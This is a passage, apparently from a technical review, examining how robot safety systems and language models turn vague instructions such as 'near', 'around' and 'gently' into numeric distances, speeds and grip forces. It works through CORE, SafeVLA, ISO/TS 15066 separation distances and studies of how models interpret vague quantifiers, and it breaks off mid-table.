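| Laptop and books | lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | cup of water | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | lit candle | 50% | 50% | 0% |
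| Balloons and paper towel | knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The collision filter did little to keep a cup from passing over a laptop, because the cup would not hit anything there. The full filter prevented every violation, but the researchers counted violations using the same regions that the filter enforces. This result shows that the arm stayed out of the column of space above the laptop, but not whether that column is wide enough.

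In a small user study, people steering the arm to move bottles completed 132 transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it. Without the filter, they broke a constraint 5 per cent of the time.

### "Around" as a number of pixels

The column above the laptop at least follows the laptop's measured size. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, set the width of one kind of region in pixels. Their system, CORE, lets a mobile robot enter a building without a map or a list of specific rules. A vision-language model, Gemma 3 27B, examines an image from the robot's camera about every four seconds and describes safe and unsafe areas using four operators:

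- ON(floor) selects the pixels that show the floor. The model uses ON for surfaces the robot could drive on.
- NEAR(table) selects the pixels that show the table.
- AROUND(sign) selects the pixels that show the sign and widens that patch with a 50-pixel kernel, which adds about 25 pixels on each side.
- BETWEEN(cones) selects the area that a rubber band would enclose if it were stretched around all the cones in the image.

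The software removes the unsafe pixels from the safe ones and uses depth readings to place both kinds on a floor grid with 20 cm cells. A cell counts as safe if at least half of the points in it are safe. The margin h is the robot's distance from the edge of the safe area, and the filter applies the same kind of barrier condition as the laptop system, with α(h) = 0.25h. Because h is in metres, an engineer can read the condition directly as a speed limit. The robot may approach the edge at up to 0.25 m per second when it is 1 m away and 0.1 m per second when it is 40 cm away.

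CORE did well in 60 simulated runs set in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. In 30 of them, the robot's own controller tried to do something unsafe, such as driving past a line of cones into a closed area. CORE prevented this in 28 runs, and it let the robot finish 29 of the 30 harmless tasks. A filter that only avoided obstacles prevented none of the unsafe actions. Another version, whose rules a language model wrote before the robot set off, prevented five. In a laboratory with a four-legged Spot robot, CORE succeeded in 13 of 15 unsafe tasks and 13 of 15 harmless ones.

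The vision-language model seems to handle the operators even without detailed definitions. In a separate test on 100 images, Gemma described the unsafe areas correctly 85 per cent of the time with the full instructions and 80 per cent with only a short description of the operators.

But the full instructions don't match the code. They tell the model that NEAR represents "the immediate physical collision buffer", while the code for NEAR is identical to the code for ON and adds no buffer. In one hospital run, the model explained that a bin and a table were solid obstacles requiring a collision buffer, and wrote NEAR for both. The resulting forbidden regions covered only the visible parts of the bin and the table, apart from rounding to the grid. (The run failed for another reason, which was that the model overlooked a wet-floor sign.)

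AROUND does add a buffer, but its width in metres depends on the camera and on how far away the object is:

sideways distance = pixels × depth / focal length

The simulated camera has a horizontal focal length of 274.9 pixels. The camera on the Spot robot has a focal length of 552 pixels, so it magnifies more. CORE ignores depth readings below 3 m and above 7 m. With the simulated camera, 25 pixels correspond to 27 cm at a depth of 3 m and 64 cm at 7 m. With Spot's camera, they correspond to 14 cm and 32 cm. These figures apply to the floor beside the object's base. Pixels beside the object's upper parts often show something behind it, and CORE places those points farther back.

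One of the warehouse tasks sent the robot to within 1 m of a working forklift. In the simulated camera's image, 25 pixels span 1 m only at a depth of 11 m, which is beyond the range CORE uses. A robot could therefore stay outside AROUND(forklift) and still pass 70 cm from the forklift's side.

The buffer also shrinks as the robot approaches. A patch of floor half a metre to the side of the forklift is inside the buffer while the simulated camera is more than 5.5 m away, and outside it once the camera is closer. Each grid cell keeps a running count of safe and unsafe points, and nearer views add more points to a cell, so later views can outweigh earlier ones. The buffer may then be widest while the robot is still too far away to need it.

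A designer could correct this by calculating the number of pixels from the depth. A 1 m buffer needs about 39 pixels on each side at a depth of 7 m and 92 at 3 m. Widening the region by five cells on the floor grid would be simpler. Either change would make the buffer a fixed distance, but the designer would still have to decide whether 1 m suits a person and a wet-floor sign as well as a forklift.

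The experiments were unlikely to reveal a problem with the kernel. Ravichandran and colleagues compared CORE with a version that received the correct rules in advance, and that version succeeded in 59 of 60 runs. Both versions use the same 50-pixel kernel, so the comparison only tests whether the model chooses the right words. They also calculate that at least 90 per cent of the robot's trips will be safe, under certain assumptions about how often the model detects an unsafe area. The calculation allows for areas that the model misses, but it takes the size of the detected areas as given.

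### Safety predicates for training

Designers who write costs for training can often avoid choosing a distance by assigning a cost only when the robot touches something. Zhang and colleagues' household robot learns from costs of 1 and 0. They define five safety predicates for SafeVLA, each of which leaves the designer something to decide.

| Predicate | What the robot does to break it | What the designer must decide |
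|---|---|---|
| Corner | collides in a cramped space | how large an area to check, and how cramped it must be |
| Blind spot | hits something it saw earlier but can't see now | how far back "earlier" goes |
| Fragile collection | damages fragile items close to the one it is handling | which items are fragile, and what counts as damage |
| Critical point | makes a precariously placed object fall, such as a knife on a table edge | what counts as precarious |
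| Dangerous equipment | touches a hazardous object, such as a lit stove | which objects are hazardous |

The algorithm for "corner" counts the map points inside a circle around the robot that the robot can reach, N, and those it can't, M. It reports a violation if N/M is at most a threshold ε and the robot has just collided with something. If the circle contains 30 reachable points and 40 unreachable ones, the ratio is 0.75, so the robot is in a corner if ε is 1 but not if ε is 0.5. The size of the circle also affects the result, because a larger circle may include more open floor. The algorithm as printed compares the squared distance with the radius r, so an engineer who enters 0.5 for half a metre will get a radius of 71 cm.

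None of the five predicates assigns a cost for coming close to something. The cost is still 0 when a gripper is 1 mm from a lit stove. This avoids the vagueness of "near", but the robot gets no warning before it makes contact.

Even physical damage may need a threshold. In the first version of their work, from March 2025, Zhang and colleagues assigned a cost of 1 when one object moved more than a distance D or turned more than an angle Θ in one time step, and a cost of 2 when two or more objects did. They measured movement as the largest change along a single axis, so an object could slide diagonally by 1.4 times D in one step without adding to the cost. A robot could also push a vase slowly to the edge of a table without adding to the cost, as long as the vase moved less than D in each step.

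Training also needs a cap on total violations. The later version sets it at 20 per cent of the number reached by FLaRe, a method that trains a robot only to complete its tasks. For the task of finding an object, this allows about 2.3 violations per episode. Zhang and colleagues say that a relative cap avoids arbitrary absolute values, but 20 per cent is still a choice, and the number of violations it permits depends on how many occurred under FLaRe. They also tried caps of 10 and 50 per cent. Stricter caps led to fewer violations, and the 10 per cent cap appeared to lower the success rate slightly.

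Across three tasks, Zhang and colleagues report an average total cost 84 per cent lower than FLaRe's and a slightly higher success rate. Most of the improvement came from fewer collisions. The cost for corners fell from 7.79 to 0.54 per episode, and the cost for blind spots from 3.73 to 1.09. The cost for dangerous equipment rose from 0.02 to 0.07, although it had been 0.22 before either kind of training. A cap on the total cost can hide such an increase because touching a stove counts the same as bumping into a wall.

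To check for missing predicates, the researchers asked GPT-4 to analyse the robots' unsafe behaviour and chose five new predicates from the results, such as hitting a wall or making an object fall. The original five already covered 95 to 100 per cent of the violations of the new ones, which is good evidence that the list covers most kinds of accident. But four of the new predicates also describe collisions, falls or mishandled equipment, so the check couldn't show whether the robot needs a rule about keeping its distance.

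Some newer methods try to avoid hand-written predicates. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a small network on simulated collisions to estimate the probability that a planned movement will touch an obstacle. On the easier level of a simulated test, the share of tasks completed without a collision was 8 percentage points higher than with the best alternative. The designers still chose a limit of 0.2 for the average probability over the 16 riskiest steps. *ShieldVLA* (2026) has a vision-language model score each scene using a rubric, on the grounds that the model's free-form judgments are too inconsistent for training. One item in the rubric is "hazardous proximity", so the model still has to interpret a vague phrase.

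### A distance calculated from stopping time

Engineers who install factory robots can calculate a distance from measurements. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 for robots that share a workspace with people, defines a protective separation distance. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates this approach. If a person comes closer than the protective separation distance, the robot has to stop, and the distance should be long enough for it to come to rest before the two can touch. In simplified form, the formula is:

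S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z

- S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes.
- S_r is the distance the robot covers while it reacts.
- S_s is the distance the robot covers while it brakes.
- C allows for a hand or arm that reaches towards the robot before the sensor detects it.
- Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the specification assumes that the person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m per second.

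Suppose a robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then slows by 2.5 m per second every second. After reacting, it takes 0.1 seconds to stop from 0.25 m per second and 0.4 seconds to stop from 1 m per second. The example below uses 0.85 m for C, a traditional allowance for an outstretched arm, and 0.10 m for measurement errors.

| Part of the distance | Robot at 0.25 m/s | Robot at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
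| Person walking, S_h | 0.32 m | 0.80 m |
| Robot reacting, S_r | 0.03 m | 0.10 m |
| Robot braking, S_s | 0.01 m | 0.20 m |
| Reach, C | 0.85 m | 0.85 m |
| Measurement errors, Z | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Total, S | 1.31 m | 2.05 m |

The faster robot needs 74 cm more. Its own movement accounts for 26 cm of this, and the extra distance the person walks while the robot is stopping accounts for 48 cm.

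A fixed buffer like CORE's stays the same at any speed, whereas this formula gives the extra room a faster robot needs. Two engineers who agree on the inputs will get the same answer, and they can check the braking distance with a test. If the robot gets better brakes or a faster sensor, the formula gives the new distance. It can do this because it replaces "too near" with a more precise condition, that the robot could fail to stop before contact.

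Engineers still have to use judgment when choosing the inputs. A walking speed of 1.6 m per second is reasonable for most factory workers, but someone might run. At 3 m per second, the two distances in the example grow to 1.59 m and 2.75 m. The allowance for reach makes up about two thirds of the slower robot's distance, and it depends on what the sensor can detect. Engineers also have to decide how large a measurement error to allow for, since a rare error may be much larger than a typical one.

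Choosing which hazard to guard against is also a judgment. The formula is meant to prevent contact with a moving robot, while a separate method in the same specification permits contact but limits its force. Neither method is designed to keep people comfortable. In the study by Gao and colleagues, a distance of 1.47 m suited 80 per cent of people for one arm position, but a robot could satisfy the formula at 1.31 m.

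The formula is of little use for the cup and the laptop. A laptop doesn't move, so S_h and C are zero, and the slower robot would need a distance of about 14 cm. That would prevent a collision, but the main danger is spilled water. To calculate a safe distance for spills, a designer would need to know how full the cup is, how high the arm carries it and how suddenly the arm might stop.

The formula also shows why a slow vision-language model can't be the only protection for people. CORE takes about 5.2 seconds on average to interpret an image, mark the unsafe areas and correct the robot's command. The robot covers 1.8 m in that time at its top speed of 0.35 m per second. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m per second covers 8.3 m, more than the 7 m range of its depth readings. A smaller version of Gemma would save about two seconds, but it described unsafe areas correctly only 67 per cent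 of the time. If someone might step out of a doorway, the robot also needs a faster sensor, whatever distance the designer chooses for "around".

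## Thresholds chosen by language models

A designer can let a language model choose a separate buffer distance for each rule, so that a robot keeps half a metre from a staircase but only ten centimetres from a chair. The navigation filter by Feng and colleagues does this with GPT-4o.

Some designers deliberately avoid letting the language model set thresholds. In *NORM-Nav*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the model choose only between "slow", "normal" and "fast", and their own code supplies the values. *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a driving system in which the model makes decisions such as changing lanes but doesn't generate safety-critical control signals.

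### From a sentence to a failure set

GPT-4o receives each instruction with a definition of the five-field form, a description of the robot's abilities and a few examples. Some instructions, like "keep 0.25 m away from cars", contain a number that the model only has to copy, but for "stay away from chairs" it has to choose one. Feng and colleagues also tried "Fruits can fall from the trees", which contains no safety word.

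The filter then converts the form into a failure set, the set of states the robot has to stay out of. A state x belongs to the failure set of a rule if

l(x) − buffer ≤ 0

The function l depends on the type of rule:

- For a rule about keeping away, l is the distance to the object.
- For a rule about speed, l is the maximum speed minus the current speed, or the same difference for turning speed if that is smaller.
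- For a rule about being careful, l is the larger of these two margins, so either distance or low speed is enough.

As printed, the formula subtracts the same buffer from distances and speeds. If the model turns "be extra careful near stairs" into a buffer of 0.5 m, a maximum speed of 0.8 m per second and a maximum turning speed of 0.8 radians per second, a robot less than 0.5 m from the stairs complies only if its speed is below 0.3 m per second (0.8 − 0.5) and its turning speed is below 0.3 radians per second. With a maximum speed of 0.4 m per second, even a stationary robot that close to the stairs would break the rule. With a buffer of zero, the robot could drive at any speed right up to the first step, because any positive distance would satisfy the formula.

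A person checking the form would probably read "0.8" as the speed limit near the stairs and wouldn't expect a larger buffer to lower it. The researchers' code may apply the buffer only to distances, which would be the easiest fix.

The printed function for speed rules also doesn't include the robot's position. As written, it would make "reduce speed near the sofa" slow the robot in every room. The software presumably applies the rule only in an area around the sofa, and the buffer would be the natural size for that area. But the buffer would then be a distance to keep in one rule and the edge of a slow zone in another.

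Another constant has a similar problem. One version of the filter intervenes when the predicted margin falls to 0.25, which corresponds to the 0.25 m radius of the robot's base. This makes sense for distances, because it keeps the robot's edge out of the buffer as well as its centre. But if the filter applies the same constant to a speed limit of 0.5 m per second, it intervenes at 0.25 m per second, half the limit.

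### What the success rates measure

Feng and colleagues tested the filter in 12 simulated environments, with five runs per instruction. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal within 35 seconds without breaking a rule or hitting anything.

| Type of rule | Example | Runs | Rule respected | Timed out | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-out zone | "Avoid rugs" | 20 | 100% | 10% | 90% |
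| Spatial relation | "Avoid going beneath ladders" | 25 | 100% | 8% | 92% |
| Buffer | "Stay away from chairs" | 10 | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Speed | "Move slowly near the sofa" | 30 | 93% | 3% | 90% |
| Combination | "Avoid table + move slowly on carpet" | 15 | 93% | 20% | 73% |
| Intent | "Be extra careful near stairs" | 10 | 100% | 40% | 60% |

The 60 per cent success rate for intent-based rules comes from only ten runs, five with the stairs and five with the falling fruit. The robot never broke the rule in these runs, and all four failures were timeouts. In two, the vision software marked too large an area as forbidden, and in the other two, the filter kept overriding the robot's planned movements. With a filter that only avoided collisions, the robot broke the rule in all ten runs, so the language rules did change its behaviour.

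The results are less clear on whether the robot stayed far enough away. The researchers don't describe a separate human standard for "away from chairs", so a run presumably counted as safe if the robot kept the distance GPT-4o had chosen. If GPT-4o had chosen 5 cm, a robot that passed a chair at 6 cm would also have counted as safe. The row for buffers also combines "stay away from chairs" with an instruction that specified 0.25 m, so it doesn't show whether the model's number worked as well as the user's.

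A separate test of the language model has the same weakness. The researchers gave GPT-4o each of 12 instructions five times. They report that it produced correct constraints in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other eight, so they counted no answer as wrong. They don't say who judged the answers or what criterion they used for "correct", so presumably they judged the answers themselves. It is easy to check whether the model copied 0.25 m into the right field, but checking the speed it chose for "slowly" requires first deciding which speeds are acceptable.

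The 52 correct answers are therefore good evidence that GPT-4o can choose the right type of rule and the right object, and fill in values that looked reasonable to the researchers, but not that those values match what the person giving the instruction had in mind. The result also doesn't measure how much the number varied between the five attempts at each instruction, and a designer could use that variation as a warning sign.

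### One model and ten words for "more"

Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, looked at the numbers themselves. The task had nothing to do with robots. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, had to divide the working time of a group of architects between three activities, following instructions like "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation". The only thing that changed between instructions was the word for the size of the increase. Tabach used ten words, which he ranked in six levels of strength:

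- slightly, marginally
- somewhat, mildly
- moderately
- considerably, substantially
- significantly
- drastically, dramatically

The model answered by calling a software tool with a percentage. Tabach ran the experiment 6,620 times, half with the model's randomness setting at zero and half at 0.7. When he asked for an exact percentage, the model always passed it to the tool correctly, so any odd results came from how it interpreted the words.

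In the first condition, the prompt didn't include how much time the architects currently spent on innovation. With randomness set to zero, the ten words produced only five median answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all produced 50 per cent in all 30 runs for each word. The stronger words produced medians of 60, 65 or 70 per cent, with "drastically" and "dramatically" the highest. "Moderately" produced a median of 45 per cent, lower than "slightly". Tabach suggests that the model may have treated the word as an instruction to keep things moderate.

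The model therefore ordered the words mostly correctly but missed several finer distinctions. Tabach didn't test an instruction without a word like "slightly", so 50 per cent may be the model's usual answer to a request for more rather than an interpretation of that word.

In the second condition, the instruction included the current percentage, and Tabach tried ten starting values from 0 to 89 per cent. In separate analyses, the starting value explained about 78 per cent of the variation in the ranked answers, and the word explained about 8 per cent. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since an increase from 75 per cent must end above 75 per cent whatever the word. The size of the increases is more informative. When the starting value was 0 or 5 per cent, the strong words led to answers about 40 percentage points higher than the weak ones. At 50 per cent, the gap was 5 points. At 75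 per cent, all ten words, including "slightly" and "drastically", had a median answer of 80 per cent.

At 75 per cent, the model could have chosen a larger increase than it did, although it is reasonable for a word to mean a smaller change when less change is possible. A person asked to drive drastically slower, for example, will brake less from 20 km/h than from 100.

The strangest results came at a starting value of 89 per cent. With the randomness set to zero, the model always made a small increase for the five weakest words. For "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", it never called the tool, usually explaining that the percentages had to add up to 100. It made no change in 29 of 30 runs for "dramatically", but in only 2 of 30 for "drastically", where it normally raised the figure to about 91 per cent. In total, it made no change in 121 of 300 runs.

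A robot whose language model behaved like this could ignore the more urgent of two instructions. Suppose it is in a narrow corridor and keeps its old buffer whenever the model doesn't return a new one. It would move a few centimetres away from a person when asked to keep "slightly" farther away, but wouldn't move at all when asked to keep "considerably" farther away. A designer can guard against this by making the robot stop or ask when the model doesn't return a number.

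Increasing the randomness didn't help much. The answers varied more, but there were still only six different medians, and the model still abstained in 103 of 300 runs at 89 per cent.

Tabach tested one model on one invented task, and only with instructions to increase something. He had no human participants, so the results don't show that the model did worse than people, who might also give the same number for "somewhat" and "mildly". He ranked the words himself, and only three of the ten appear in the linguistic lists that inspired his scale.

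### How models compare with people

Other researchers have compared language models directly with people, mostly on words for amounts, such as "many". Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed pictures of black squares and white circles to 240 people and five models. Each chose whether "a few", "some", "many" or "most" of the objects were squares, then estimated the percentage. The estimate shows whether a model misjudged the picture or used the word differently from people.

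The two models trained to reason at length before answering, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, estimated the percentages better than the other three. They also put the words in roughly the same order as people did, from "a few" to "most", but used them for different percentages. For "many", the middle half of people's answers lay between 40 and 80 per cent, compared with 30 to 50 per cent for the reasoning models. People used "most" most frequently for 91 to 100 per cent, and the reasoning models for 51 to 70 per cent. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, often used "most" for less than half of the objects.

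A robot told to keep most of an aisle clear might therefore leave 55 per cent of it clear, which is literally correct but perhaps not what the user wanted. The language of the instruction could also matter. The people and models answered in six languages, and GLM-4.6V's choices varied across languages in ways that people's didn't. In Greek, for example, it chose mainly "a few" and "most".

How a researcher asks the question also affects the result. For *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) collected 20,300 ratings from 203 people, who used a slider to rate how accurately statements like "There are many horses in the image" described photographs. The 1,089 photographs contained between 2 and 100 objects of the named kind. As the number of objects grew, average ratings rose for "many" and "a lot of" and fell for "few" and "a few".

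The researchers tested five vision-language models in three ways. They measured how likely each model was to produce a statement, asked it to score the statement from 0 to 100, and had it choose the best statement from a list. The three methods often gave different results. For "many", the correlation between people's ratings and those of the model Molmo was −0.17 when measured by likelihood and 0.28 when Molmo chose from a list, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The models that answered when asked for a score mostly gave numbers close to 0 or 100, and two of them accepted "some" for any number of objects.

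A model may be unreliable at checking its own thresholds. It might choose a buffer of 0.4 m for "not near" and then judge that a robot 0.4 m from a person is near. Wong and colleagues found this kind of inconsistency between using a word and judging it, though they didn't test distances.

In *MASP*, Gao, Ding and Liu (2025) asked about lengths in centimetres, which is the closest comparison to distance. In the English version, they told 11 language models that a 120 cm plant is tall and an 80 cm plant is short. They then asked whether it followed that a plant of another height, from 60 to 140 cm, was "tall", "very tall", "slightly tall" and so on. They gave 120 people the same two reference heights, in English or Chinese, and asked them to fill in the range of heights that each phrase covers.

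Both people and models required a taller plant for "very tall" than for "tall". With weaker words like "relatively", people's agreement that the description fit peaked at heights like 110 cm and then fell, while the models became more likely to agree as the plant got taller, even for "slightly tall". For GPT-4o in English, the correlation with people's answers was 0.87 for "tall" alone and 0.70 for "slightly tall".

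Part of this difference may come from the method. A person who fills in a range must give an upper limit, while a model that answers yes or no to one height at a time might take "slightly tall" to mean "at least slightly tall". Still, a designer should know which reading a model uses, because a missing upper limit only wastes space when a robot has to stay slightly away from a wall, but could be dangerous when the robot may drive slightly faster.

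These results probably apply in part to distances. A capable model will almost certainly choose a larger buffer for "far away from" than for "not too close to", because even the models in these studies mostly ordered the words correctly. There is less reason to trust the size of the buffer. Percentages have fixed ends at 0 and 100, and Gao, Ding and Liu supplied two reference heights, but "stay away from the stairs" provides neither fixed limits nor reference distances. However, a model can use general information about stairs. Newer models may also do better, because most of the models in these comparisons are fairly old, and Gao, Ding and Liu found that models with higher scores on general tests answered more like people.

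None of these studies asked people and models to choose a distance for the same robot in the same place. Researchers could make this comparison using data from the stopping-distance experiment with the humanoid robot. A model given the same descriptions should choose distances between about 0.88 and 1.47 m, and larger ones when the robot's arms are stretched out.

### Judging danger from a robot's camera

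Some tests from 2026 are more closely related to robots, but they ask models to judge a situation rather than choose a limit. *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?* (Rudas and Kuzmenko, 2026) tested three small open models on sorting 1,243 images from a robot's camera into four levels of danger, based on how close people were. Without extra training, the models scored between 0.21 and 0.23 on a combined measure of accuracy, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing.

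Qwen2.5-VL found about 40 per cent of the most dangerous scenes, while the other two models found less than 3 per cent. With extra training and a longer prompt, it found 79 per cent, but it also raised many false alarms. The models were no better at locating the person in images they classified correctly than in those they misclassified, so a correct label didn't mean that a model had looked at the right part of the image. The models had only 2 to 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, so larger ones could well do much better. The researchers assigned the danger levels by eye, without measuring distances.

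*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) tested whether three models could predict unsafe situations in recordings of mobile robots. The researchers defined "unsafe" mainly by the distance to the nearest pedestrian, with a threshold of 0.6 m for one set of recordings and 0.5 m for the other. A robot 0.55 m from a pedestrian would be labelled unsafe in the first set but only "potentially unsafe" in the second. A model that predicts these labels well is useful, but the researchers chose the thresholds, so its accuracy doesn't show that it would choose good ones itself.

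### Letting the model adjust an existing formula

A designer can also give the model only part of the decision. Bastin, Hasegawa and colleagues, in *GPTAlly*, start with an existing formula for the danger that a robot arm poses to a person working across the table. GPT-4 reads what the person says, such as "I am not confident with robots, please be careful", and chooses a factor g between 0 and 2. In simplified form, the danger score is:

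danger = S(f × g)

Here f combines the gripper's speed with its distance from the nearest part of the person's body, and S is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. The robot stops when the score exceeds 0.8.

With the standard S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^−x), the score reaches 0.8 when f × g is about 1.39. The robot therefore stops when f reaches about 1.39 for an ordinary user (g = 1), 0.92 for a nervous user (g = 1.5) and 2.77 for a confident user (g = 0.5).

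The extreme factors don't work as intended. A factor of 2 is supposed to mean that the user wants the robot to stay still while they share the workspace, but the formula only lowers the stopping point to 0.69. With a factor of 0, f × g is always 0, so the score no longer depends on speed or distance. The formula has a separate value for contact, but that comes too late to prevent a collision.

A more general problem is that a user's confidence doesn't reduce the injury a collision would cause. The original formula estimates how badly the robot could injure someone, and the factor adjusts the result for how safe that person feels. It makes sense for a robot to keep farther away from a nervous user, but less sense for it to move closer to a confident one than the injury estimate allows. A designer could avoid this by rejecting factors below 1, so that the model can only add caution.

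Bastin and colleagues asked GPT-4 and 32 people to choose a suitable factor for 12 user statements. GPT-4's factors rose and fell roughly in line with the people's averages. It even chose a higher factor for a user who felt heartbroken. This is the most direct evidence among these studies that a language model can choose a safety setting for a robot much as people would. But the participants filled in online forms and never stood next to the robot. Choosing 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 2 is also easier than choosing a distance. The researchers recommend the system for situations where mistakes have minimal consequences.

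In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026) let a language model adjust a simulated car's driving in response to remarks like "I am feeling dizzy". The car's planner adds up penalties for each path, including those for sharp steering, leaving the middle of the lane and collision risk, and chooses the path with the lowest total. The model sets six of the weights in this total, each a whole number from 1 to 10, and a target speed. It can't change a very large additional penalty for paths whose collision probability exceeds a fixed limit.

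The software divides each weight by the average of all six to keep the total in a range that suits the planner, so raising one weight reduces the effect of the others. Suppose all six weights are 5 and a passenger says "Please be quick". If the model raises the weight for keeping up speed to 10, the average rises from 5 to 5.83, and each of the other five weights loses 14 per cent of its effect. These include the weight for collision risk, even though the model didn't change that number. The additional penalty still rules out the riskiest paths in practice, but the car will accept slightly more risk below that limit.

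The passenger has to approve each change before it takes effect, but sees only a description in everyday language, not the numbers that the vague request was translated into. The approval step can catch a misunderstanding, for example if the car is about to speed up for a dizzy passenger. It is less likely to catch a wrong amount, because "the car will drive more slowly" could mean a reduction of 2 km/h or 20 km/h.

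### Limiting the values a model can choose

The simplest safeguard is a short list of permitted values. The prompt in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) tells a model to set a car's maximum tracking error, which is how far the car may stray from its lane, to 3, 5 or 10. The model may change this value only if the user clearly asks. If the user describes the road with words like "maybe" or "seems", the model must pick the most likely type of road. An engineer can test all three values in advance, which isn't possible if the model can write any number.

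*Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) uses ranges instead of lists for a robot arm that pours water, coffee beans and other things. Claude Sonnet 4 interprets the instruction and calls tools such as "pour", with a target container, a tilt angle and a duration. Software rejects any call that lacks a required field, has a number outside fixed limits, or specifies a container that isn't in the scene. Another program plans the movement and tests it for collisions before the arm moves.

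The arm completed 72.5 per cent of 40 pouring trials, compared with 50 per cent for a fixed script. A version without the fixed order of steps completed 47.5 per cent. That version kept the checks on the model's numbers, so the difference doesn't show how much those checks helped. The researchers counted a trial as successful if the contents reached the right container and the arm put the first one back. They didn't test whether the tilt angle suited the wording of the instruction.

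Range checks are good at catching gross errors. If a designer allows buffers from 0.2 to 2 m, the software will reject a buffer of 0.02 m caused by a misplaced decimal point. But it will accept either 0.2 m or 1.5 m for "well away from the stairs". The designer can count only on the lower limit, so that distance has to be safe even if the model chooses it every time.

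## Turning "gently" into force

An engineer who reads "stay away from the stairs" knows to set a minimum distance, but still has to choose the number. With "put the glass down gently", the engineer also has to choose which quantity to limit. It could be how hard the fingers squeeze the glass, how hard the glass hits the table, how fast the arm moves, or how stiff the arm is, meaning how strongly its motors resist when something pushes it off its path.

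Limiting one of these doesn't limit the others. A slow arm can still crush a glass, and an arm with a light grip can still set it down hard. The filter by Brunke and colleagues implements "caution" as a slower approach and has no effect on the grip.

"Gently" also needs a lower limit on force. A robot with enough room can obey "stay away" by moving farther off, but a gripper that keeps reducing its force will eventually drop the glass. In *VisForce*, Lee and Lim (2026) trained a robot hand on forces that were too low, suitable, and too high. The table gives the force they specified for each finger.

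| Object | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | 0.12 N (slips) | 0.4 N | 1.0 N (breaks) |
| Toothpaste tube | 0.15 N (slips) | 0.4 N | 0.8 N (leaks) |
| Rigid object | 0.5–0.7 N | 1.0–1.4 N | 1.5–2.0 N |

Even the low setting for the rigid object is above the suitable force for the egg, so no single light-grip force would work for both. These figures are forces at the hand's actuators, which aren't exactly the forces on the eggshell.

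A robot can also fail when it is told the right amount of force. When Lee and Lim wrote the desired force into the text instruction, the hand lifted the egg without dropping or damaging it in 35 or 40 per cent of 20 attempts, depending on how the system represented the current force. It succeeded in 70 per cent when they drew the desired force as arrows at the fingertips in a picture of the goal.

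### Labelling recordings by grip strength

Most users will say "gently", not "0.4 newtons", so a robot needs a link from the word to a force. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tabero*, created one by recording a simulated robot at known gripper settings and adding the words afterwards. The robot puts groceries into a basket and has simulated touch sensors in its fingertips. Its gripper behaves like a spring with a damper:

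F = K_p (p_target − p) + K_d (v_target − v)

Here p is the gap between the fingers, v is the speed at which the gap changes, and the targets are the values that the software requests. At first contact, the K_d part dominates, so a lower K_d softens the impact. Once the fingers have stopped moving, only the first part matters:

grip force ≈ K_p × δ

The distance δ is how much farther the fingers would close if the object weren't there. If δ is 2 cm, a K_p of 2,000 newtons per metre gives 40 N, 500 gives 10 N, and 200 gives 4 N.

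The researchers set K_p to 100, 25 and 10 per cent of the simulator's default. They replayed the same arm movements at each setting and reduced K_d in proportion. They added "firmly" or "tightly" to the instructions for recordings at the default setting, and "gently" or "softly" to those for recordings at the two lower settings. "Gently" therefore refers to a fraction of a default setting, and the researchers chose that fraction.

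The same setting also produces different forces on different objects, because δ depends on the object's width. The grip averaged 23.0 N on the alphabet soup at the 25 per cent setting and 22.6 N on the barbecue sauce at the full setting. A recording labelled "gently" can thus involve slightly more force than one labelled "firmly".

The researchers then trained a vision-language-action model, with touch as an extra input, to predict both the movement of the gripper and the forces at its fingertips. A separate controller carries out the predictions:

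target force = 1.6 × predicted force

new gap = predicted gap − k × (target force − measured force)

If the grip is weaker than the target, the fingers close further, and if it is stronger, they open. (The paper prints a plus sign before k, which would do the opposite, so the software presumably uses a minus.) The designer also chose the factor of 1.6, which turns a prediction of 5 N into a target of 8 N. The gripper tracked the predicted force accurately only with both the extra 60 per cent and the correction from the sensors.

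The policy's grip force for "gently" depended on the recordings used to train it. After training with the 25 per cent setting, its average force for "gently" and "softly" was 8.5 N, and it completed 79 per cent of the tasks. With the 10 per cent setting, the force was 3.7 N and the success rate 52 per cent. For "firmly" and "tightly", the two versions used 31.3 N and 32.4 N. A third version, trained without force targets, learned only to open and close the gripper. The word made almost no difference to its force, which was 34.6 N for "gently" and 35.8 N for "firmly", but this version completed 87 per cent of the "gently" tasks.

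The force targets mattered more than touch input. A policy trained with force targets but no touch input averaged 3.1 N for "gently" and succeeded in 45 per cent of those tasks. Policies with touch input but no force targets succeeded in 1 per cent. In both cases the low-level controller still used the force sensors.

### Words the policy hadn't learned

Wu and colleagues also tested the policy trained on the 10 per cent setting with two words that weren't in the training data, "lightly" and "forcefully". Peak force in the table is the average of the highest 5 per cent of readings in a trial.

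| Word | In training | Average grip force | Peak grip force | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gently", "softly" | yes | 3.7 N | 11.4 N | 52% |
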